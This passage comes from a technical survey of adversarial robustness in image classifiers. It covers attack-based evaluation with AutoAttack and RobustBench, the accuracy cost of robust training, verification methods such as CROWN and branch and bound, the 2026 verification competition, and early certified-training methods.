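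A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. With 100 steps per run, a picture that survives all four has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 random trials. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why combining different attacks helps. They come from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are the percentages of test pictures each network still classified correctly.

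| Attack | Mądry | Atzmon | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| APGD, DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

Testing the Atzmon network with only the cross-entropy loss would have overestimated its robustness by nearly 40 points. On the Xiao network, the gradient-free attack beat every gradient-based one, which is one of the warning signs on the 2018 list, and FAB found no adversarial examples.

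Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher, and the network's developers had used an unusually large amount of computation in their own attack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Random defences also did badly once the attacks averaged over the randomness. The accuracy of one fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

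*RobustBench* (2020) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark. Each track fixes the dataset, the norm and ε, and runs the same AutoAttack test on every model. The leaderboard also records clean accuracy, architecture and any use of extra training data. It lists each defence's best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

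Robust accuracy depends on ε and the norm, so scores should be compared only when both are the same. Wei and colleagues trained their networks in 2026 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, then ran AutoAttack with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected from RobustBench, the average robust accuracy is 76.36% on the ℓ2 track and 53.44% on the ℓ∞ track. The models also differ between the tracks, which may explain part of the gap.

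Raising the loss doesn't always change the network's answer, so Wei and colleagues look for the change to the image that shifts the class probabilities as a whole the most. For a small change δ, the shift is about ½δᵀF(x)δ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to each combination of pixels. The largest shift is along F's principal eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, F has 3,072 rows, but they compute the eigenvector from a matrix with ten, one for each class. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and their published algorithm takes its step without choosing between the two directions, one of which may make the network more confident in the right answer.

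### More data and larger networks

Adversarial training overfits in a way that ordinary training mostly does not. Partway through training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 53.42% for their CIFAR-10 network, trained with plain PGD, and 53.08% for TRADES. The networks weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that some of the apparent advantage of newer losses came from when training stopped.

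This kind of overfitting also suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are too few. Ford and colleagues had seen the same problem in noise training. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled pictures from outside the dataset and reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest CIFAR-10 figure at ε = 8/255 in Croce and Hein's comparison.

Collecting suitable pictures is slow and expensive, so researchers began to generate them. Gowal and colleagues produced extra training pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Training*). Wang and colleagues later got further improvements from better diffusion models.

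As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, from Amini and colleagues. As the numbers in its name indicate, it has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. The number of weights grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so it has about nine times as many as WideResNet-28-10, another common choice in this field. The newest of the 98 models on this track date from 2024.

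| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training (Rice) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures (Carmon) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (Amini) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

That is a big improvement, and clean accuracy rose too. Still, the best network misclassifies 6.4% of pictures before any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 18.3% with changes of at most 8 grey levels.

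ImageNet is harder, and its track uses half the ε, 4/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an ImageNet network that scored 63.4% on clean images. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's catalogue average 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scaling study of CIFAR-10 that trained wide residual networks on large sets of synthetic pictures. Robust accuracy rose with network and dataset size, and the quality of the synthetic pictures made a big difference. But the study found a plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures were no longer valid examples of their class and fooled people as well. If that's right, the realistic ceiling at this ε is about 90% rather than 100%, and the record is about 15 points below it.

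Zimmerli and colleagues ran a broader experiment of their own, on 36 image models trained on anywhere from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured how often a set of alterations made a model misclassify a picture it had got right. Ten times as much training data went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower on average, and a model ten times as large with one 13.4 points lower. Their fitted line for data is

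failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

This gives about 36% for 1.2 million pictures and 23% for 22 billion, a modest improvement for 18,000 times as much data. The effects of model size and dataset size also overlap, since larger models tended to be trained on larger datasets (correlation 0.59). Careful data selection could matter more than volume. DINOv2-G, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%, slightly below the rates of models trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

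These figures don't extend the CIFAR-10 results, though. The alterations included coloured masks, inserted objects and changes of artistic style, with no limit on their size, and the attacker had no access to the network. A model could do well on all of them and still fail against a PGD attack confined to a small ball around each image.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report the clean accuracy of their own network but not that of an ordinary network. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench models. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the robust models are on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of architecture, since the average shrinks to 7.6 points when the robust models are compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Many of these matches are approximate, but the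 gap is 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match, so the approximation doesn't seem to have distorted the result.

The record network is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, where every match is exact, the average gap is 8.5 points. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, at 14.0 points for exact matches.

The record CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. This six-point loss in accuracy means nearly thirteen times as many mistakes for someone whose pictures nobody is attacking.

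### What surviving an attack is worth

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a sceptic could say that they prove nothing. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Stronger attacks have often lowered reported accuracies. In Croce and Hein's survey, for example, AutoAttack reduced one network's robust accuracy from the reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

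But some defences lost far less accuracy than others. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy in its developers' strongest test. Athalye and colleagues, who had just broken most of the other defences from the same conference, measured 47%. AutoAttack brought the released version down to 44.04% in 2020. Mądry and colleagues had published their code and invited others to attack their networks. AutoAttack lowered TRADES's accuracy by only 3.4 points, and that of the network with extra unlabelled pictures by 3.0. If these networks had merely been hiding their gradients, such varied attacks, including one that uses no gradients, should have lowered their accuracy far more.

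This is good evidence that PGD training makes networks more robust, and that the accuracy figures for these networks are roughly right. It gives much less support to a new defence, which has no such history. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, whereas AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, and Croce and Hein presented it only as a minimum test for new defences. The 75.28% record is an AutoAttack figure, and it deserves less confidence than the 44.04% because fewer people have tried to lower it, and for fewer years.

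The reply also concerns averages. A figure that moves by only three points in three years is strong evidence about the network as a whole, but very little evidence about whether a particular image is safe. The figure also holds only for the norm and ε used in the test, since, as Athalye and colleagues noted, training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

For the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's survey, a proof limits how many failures AutoAttack could have missed. The network came from a method designed to make such proofs possible. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% at ε = 0.3, and the network's developers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test digits were safe. AutoAttack can therefore have missed failures on at most 0.64% of the digits, or 64 out of 10,000. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that, for large perturbations on CIFAR-10,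 networks with provable guarantees could not yet compete with the accuracy that adversarial training achieved under attack.

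## Proving that a fixed network is robust, 2010–2026

The proof that limited what AutoAttack could have missed on MNIST required checking, for each image of a digit, whether any input in the perturbation set made the margin negative. Each check covers only the set around one image, so every new image needs its own proof.

### On and off units

Most of the networks in this research use ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise.

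For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the margin is a linear function of the pixels, and linear programming can find its minimum quickly. But the pattern changes from one input to another, and a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

Many units stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set. The verifier has to consider separate cases only for the others, called unstable units, so two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

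A network with two units is enough to show how the main methods work. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If the margin is 2.5 − y, the network is robust as long as y never reaches 2.5. With two units, there are only four cases to check.

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
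| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible output is 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the network is robust.

### Exact methods

Pulina and Tacchella made an early attempt to verify networks automatically in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their networks used smooth S-shaped units instead of ReLUs. They replaced each curve with a coarse set of boxes that contained it and gave the result to a logic solver. If the solver found a violation, they checked it on the real network. If it was a false alarm, the boxes were too coarse, so they used finer boxes and tried again. This worked only for networks with at most around 20 hidden units.

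Katz, Barrett and colleagues handled larger networks in *Reluplex* (2017), which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one by one, and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the corrections keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units but only five inputs.

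According to Ladner and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu collection with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake took another route in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). They gave every unstable unit a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If the sum z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the output h has to satisfy

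h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z, so the unit is on. When a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero. A general-purpose solver then searches over the zeros and ones. Tjeng and colleagues first computed tight ranges for every z, which showed that most units were stable and needed no variable. This let them handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST network and ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that the other 95.62% had none.

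### Interval bounds

Exact methods can take exponentially long, so verifiers usually begin with something cheaper: a range that certainly contains every possible output.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. It is easiest to write with a centre c and a radius r, so that each value lies between c − r and c + r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

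centre: Wc + b
radius: |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Negative weights move the centre down, but every weight makes the radius larger. A ReLU then simply replaces negative ends of the range with zero.

In the small network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so both sums have centre 0 and radius 2, and range from −2 to 2. After the ReLU, each unit ranges from 0 to 2, so their sum, y, ranges from 0 to 4. The bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the verifier returns "undecided" even though the network is robust.

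The interval method discarded the units' shared dependence on x₂. The first unit can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once, but their separate ranges allow it. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer. But the method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, which makes it attractive for training.

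### Linear bounds

CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), keep more of this information. They bound each unit's output by two straight lines instead of two numbers. For an unstable unit whose sum lies between l and u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For l = −2 and u = 2, this is z/2 + 1. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

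The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, substituting lines until only the inputs remain. Where a unit has a positive weight, an upper bound on the output uses the upper line, and where the weight is negative it uses the lower one. Here both weights are positive:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The margin is now at least −0.5, which is better but still leaves robustness undecided.

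Linear bounds aren't always tighter than interval bounds. Setting α = 1 for both units gives the lower bound y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, which is weaker than the interval method's y ≥ 0. With α = 0, the linear method also gives y ≥ 0. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes and tighten the bound.

### A barrier for units taken one at a time

The upper line and the steepest and flattest lower lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Letting the variable a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. CROWN and DeepPoly use only one lower line per unit, so it seemed possible that a solver using every triangle in full would prove much more.

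In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that the existing verifiers based on linear programming all fit into one framework. They then computed the best bounds that any method in this framework could give for ReLU networks, some trained normally and others robustly, on MNIST and CIFAR. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds did little to close the gap between what PGD could break and what the existing verifiers could prove.

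The small network shows why. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums are 1 and each unit returns 1. The triangles also allow both units to return 1.5 there at once, which makes y = 3. So 3 is the lowest upper bound the triangles can give, however much computation is used.

One of several ways around the barrier is to add constraints that involve several units at once. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is true for every input, and a relaxation that includes it gives the exact answer, though here the constraint is the very thing to be proved. In a large network, the verifier derives such constraints for groups of units small enough that it can check the cases, and adds them to the relaxation of the whole network. It can't include every group because, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes, finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than solving the original problem.

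That paper also found that tying units together isn't strictly necessary. A triangle constrains a unit's output using only the sum z, but a verifier can use all the inputs to that sum. For the first unit, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is never negative, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact, even though each constraint involves only one unit.

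A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, but the paper gives a fast routine for finding the ones that matter. In its experiments, a fast algorithm using them proved more than the best possible algorithm limited by the barrier. Even with these constraints, the relaxation is not exact for networks in general.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with the case analysis of exact methods. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If that bound is inconclusive, it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each separately. It then keeps splitting only the cases that remain undecided.

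For the small network, the steps are:

1. Bound the whole problem. The linear bound is 3, and the proof needs something below 2.5.
2. Suppose the first unit is off. Then y is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
3. Suppose the first unit is on. Then y is at most x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3, so this case needs another split.
4. If the second unit is also on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Both cases are finished.

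The verifier settled three cases instead of four. With hundreds of unstable units, such savings can determine whether the search finishes in seconds or never finishes. If the margin had been 1.9 − y instead, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = 2.

Verifiers can also split the input ranges. This works for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is impractical for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

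The most successful verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which it optimises for the intermediate layers as well as the final one. The β handles information from the splits. Take the case in which both units of the small network are off, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding these shows that x₁ cannot be positive, yet a program that only remembers the original ranges would still allow x₁ = 1. For any β of at least zero,

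x₁ ≤ x₁ − β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − 2β)x₁

because both brackets are zero or negative. With β = ½ the right-hand side is zero, which is the correct bound. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps too, so it needs no linear-programming solver for each case, and graphics processors can bound many cases in parallel.

The current version adds cutting planes, extra constraints that can tie several units together. It can also split nonlinear functions other than ReLUs and, for smaller networks, fall back on mixed-integer programming. In 2025 the team added a method that discards parts of a case where no violation is possible. The team reports that this cut the total running time by over half on one set of control problems.

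### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, however many problems the benchmark contains.

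Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, many of them unrelated to images. These were the top five, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
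| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The results counted as wrong included claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties for wrong results, which its developer blames on a late bug in the step that wrote out the counterexamples.

Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Its methods are largely familiar, including adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, although the scoring is automatic.

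The next table gives the share of problems in the image benchmarks that the leading tools solved, meaning either proved or refuted. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and use the version of the rules that allowed no numerical tolerance.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
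|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 network | 18 | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 45 | 95.6% | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| challenging_certified_training_2026 | 60 | – | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |

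These results aren't certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, and made them harder by removing images that plain CROWN could verify. All the traffic-sign successes were counterexamples to robustness, and no tool proved any sign safe.

The clearest progress since 2025 is on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 31 more problems out of 200. On TinyImageNet and the transformers, its results changed by only two problems in either direction. Small changes in the table mean little because the organisers don't appear to use exactly the same problems every year. Tools that solved every problem in a benchmark in both years found different numbers of counterexamples. PyRAT improved from 43.0% to 59.5% on CIFAR-100, but it also moved to a machine with a graphics processor that year.

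The number of competing tools grew from seven to thirteen, but α,β-CROWN won both times. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did in 2025, that branch and bound with linear bounds, run on graphics processors, works best.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of what branching contributes. On challenging_certified_training_2026, SuperSimple found all 11 of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but none of its 27 proofs. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 problems respectively. So on these hard benchmarks, a standard attack finds most of the counterexamples that any entrant finds, and nearly all the extra computation goes into proofs.

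### Disputed answers

Nobody knows the correct answer to most of the competition's problems in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2025 the organisers found that this rule was fragile, because rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

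NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, came first on CIFAR-100 under the exact rule, with 190 claimed proofs out of 200. Under the tolerant rule, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs, and its score fell from 1,900 to −1,140.

A tolerance can also count against a correct proof. Earlier competitions had applied it to the allowed inputs as well, which slightly enlarges the perturbation set. A network can be robust on the original set but not on the larger one, so two contradictory answers can each be correct for one of the sets.

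For 2026 the organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. The input must lie exactly inside the original set, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. Only an exact violation of the property can overturn another tool's proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. This makes the results reproducible, but some borderline contradictions now go unpenalised.

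In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received no penalty, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The benchmark's designers had already removed pictures for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its perfect score deserves a lot of suspicion until someone confirms it. Because of the rescaling, that score also lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points.

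Other claimed proofs come from methods that aren't meant to give strict proofs. SobolBox samples the outputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees. Two benchmarks do have answers their designers know in advance or counterexamples they hid on purpose, and α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer came on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. It would be better for every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, which the organisers list as a long-term goal.

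### Size, time and rounding

The networks in these benchmarks are mostly small or unusually easy to verify. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only around 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their designers cut the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. Each pixel may change by only one grey level. VGG16 is far larger, with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems let only one pixel change. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds. The competition includes no network like the WideResNet-94-16 that holds the record under AutoAttack.

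Verifiers run out of time even on networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier. Before choosing the problems for challenging_certified_training_2026, its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
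| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The timeouts leave it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, and those attempts alone used about 35 days of computing.

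The competition's 60 problems contain many more hard cases than these test sets do. Kaulen took ten problems from each network, three of which had timed out in his own runs. The 63.3% result is therefore respectable, but it isn't an estimate of how often verification succeeds on an ordinary picture.

Rounding is a problem even when a verifier completes its proof. Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after every operation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers are cancelled first. Two programs that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network.

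Rounding differences don't matter for a picture with a comfortable margin. But if the smallest margin is tiny, a real machine may still give a wrong label, even when the margin has been proved to stay above zero in exact arithmetic. The verifier's own calculations round too, so its bound may be slightly off. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which it needs for large networks.

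## Training for provable robustness with relaxations and intervals, 2017–2021

Ordinary networks are hard to verify, so in 2017 researchers began to change the network instead of the verifier. At every training step, they computed a robustness bound and adjusted the weights to improve it, aiming to make the network both more robust and easier to verify.

### Minimising an upper bound

Adversarial training relies on PGD, which can miss the worst-case image. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8 and ε = 0.1. PGD, run for 200 steps with ten random restarts, failed to change the network's label, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same ε that the network labelled a 2.

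Certified training replaces PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss with an upper bound. For each wrong class, a verifier computes a lower bound on the correct score minus that class's score. If m(x, ε) is the list of these bounds, then for the cross-entropy loss

max over δ in the ball of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ L(−m(x, ε), y)

The right-hand side uses the negated bounds in place of the network's scores, and training minimises its average over the images. When the right-hand side is small, the true worst-case loss is also small, even against attacks invented later.

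The small network from the previous section shows how much the choice of bound matters. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its margin is 2.5 − y. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input (x₁ = x₂ = 0) | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
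| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain why minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safer than minimising a lower bound. An attack gives only a lower bound, so training against it may favour networks whose errors the attack misses. Training on an upper bound tends to avoid networks for which the bound is loose, because their loss is overestimated.

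### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the triangular relaxation that verifiers use for unstable ReLUs. Minimising the margin over this relaxation is a linear program, but solving one for every image and every wrong class at each training step would take far too long.

They avoided this by using the dual, a companion problem in which every admissible solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They don't look for the best solution. They write one down with a formula, which gives

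margin ≥ m₀ − ε‖g‖₁ − Σ |ℓⱼ|·νⱼ

This formula treats every unstable unit, whose sum lies between ℓ and u, as a straight line through zero with slope u/(u − ℓ). The margin of this simplified network on the unaltered picture is m₀, and g lists the slopes of that margin with respect to the pixels. The term ε‖g‖₁ is the most an attacker can reduce that margin by changing each pixel by up to ε. The last sum corrects for the simplification. It covers the unstable units that lower the margin, and νⱼ is the rate at which the simplified margin falls as the sum of unit j rises.

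In the small network, both slopes are ½ and m₀ is 2.5. The attacker can reduce this by 1, and each of the two units lowers it by another 1, so the bound is −0.5, the same as the linear bound in the table.

Finding ℓ and u for every unit takes the most computation. Wong and Kolter apply the same formula layer by layer, which requires sending a separate signal through the network for each input pixel and each unstable unit. Their MNIST network had only two convolutional layers, but it took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

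With ε = 0.1, the robustly trained network classified 98.20% of the unaltered test digits correctly and had a certified accuracy of 94.18%. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 95.89%, so its true robust accuracy was between 94.18% and 95.89%. An ordinary network of the same design classified 98.93% of the unaltered digits correctly, but the bound could not certify any of them.

The bound can also flag possible attacks when the correct label is unknown. If it proves that the predicted label stays the same everywhere within ε of an image, that image can't be an altered copy, within ε, of one that the network would have labelled correctly and differently. Images without such a proof are flagged. This never misses an attack within ε, but it also flags some harmless images.

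### Raghunathan's semidefinite bound

At the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the size of ∇f, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, for networks with one hidden layer. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ anywhere in the ball.

In such a network, the picture affects the gradient only by determining which units are on. Raghunathan and colleagues let each unit's state be any number between 0 and 1, and look for the combination that gives the steepest gradient. This problem is still very hard, so they relax it by replacing products of pairs of unknowns with the entries of a matrix, and requiring only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The result is a semidefinite program, which standard methods can solve.

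On the small network, the semidefinite bound gives y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is then at least 0.08, so the bound proves the network robust, which no method that uses only the triangles can do.

The correction doesn't depend on the image, so the method needs one matrix for each pair of classes, or 45 for the ten digits. Computing the top eigenvectors of nine of these matrices at each step takes the most computation during training. The network had 500 hidden units and reached a clean accuracy of 95.8% on MNIST and a certified accuracy of at least 65% at ε = 0.1.

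On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's much higher figure came from a deeper network. They also trained a network with the same design as Raghunathan's, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Bound used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear programming | 78% | 7% | 74% |

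Each network gets good certificates from the bound it was trained with and almost none from the other bound, even though both networks resist PGD reasonably well. Certified accuracy can therefore depend heavily on whether the verifier matches the training method. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, reduced this dependence with a tighter semidefinite bound for ReLU networks of any depth. The bound gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained with other methods.

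### Boxes and zonotopes in DiffAI

DiffAI (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applies abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to training neural networks. Abstract interpretation runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once, using a simple shape that contains every value the program could produce. DiffAI passes such a shape through the network layer by layer and computes gradients through the whole process, so that training can shrink the final shape.

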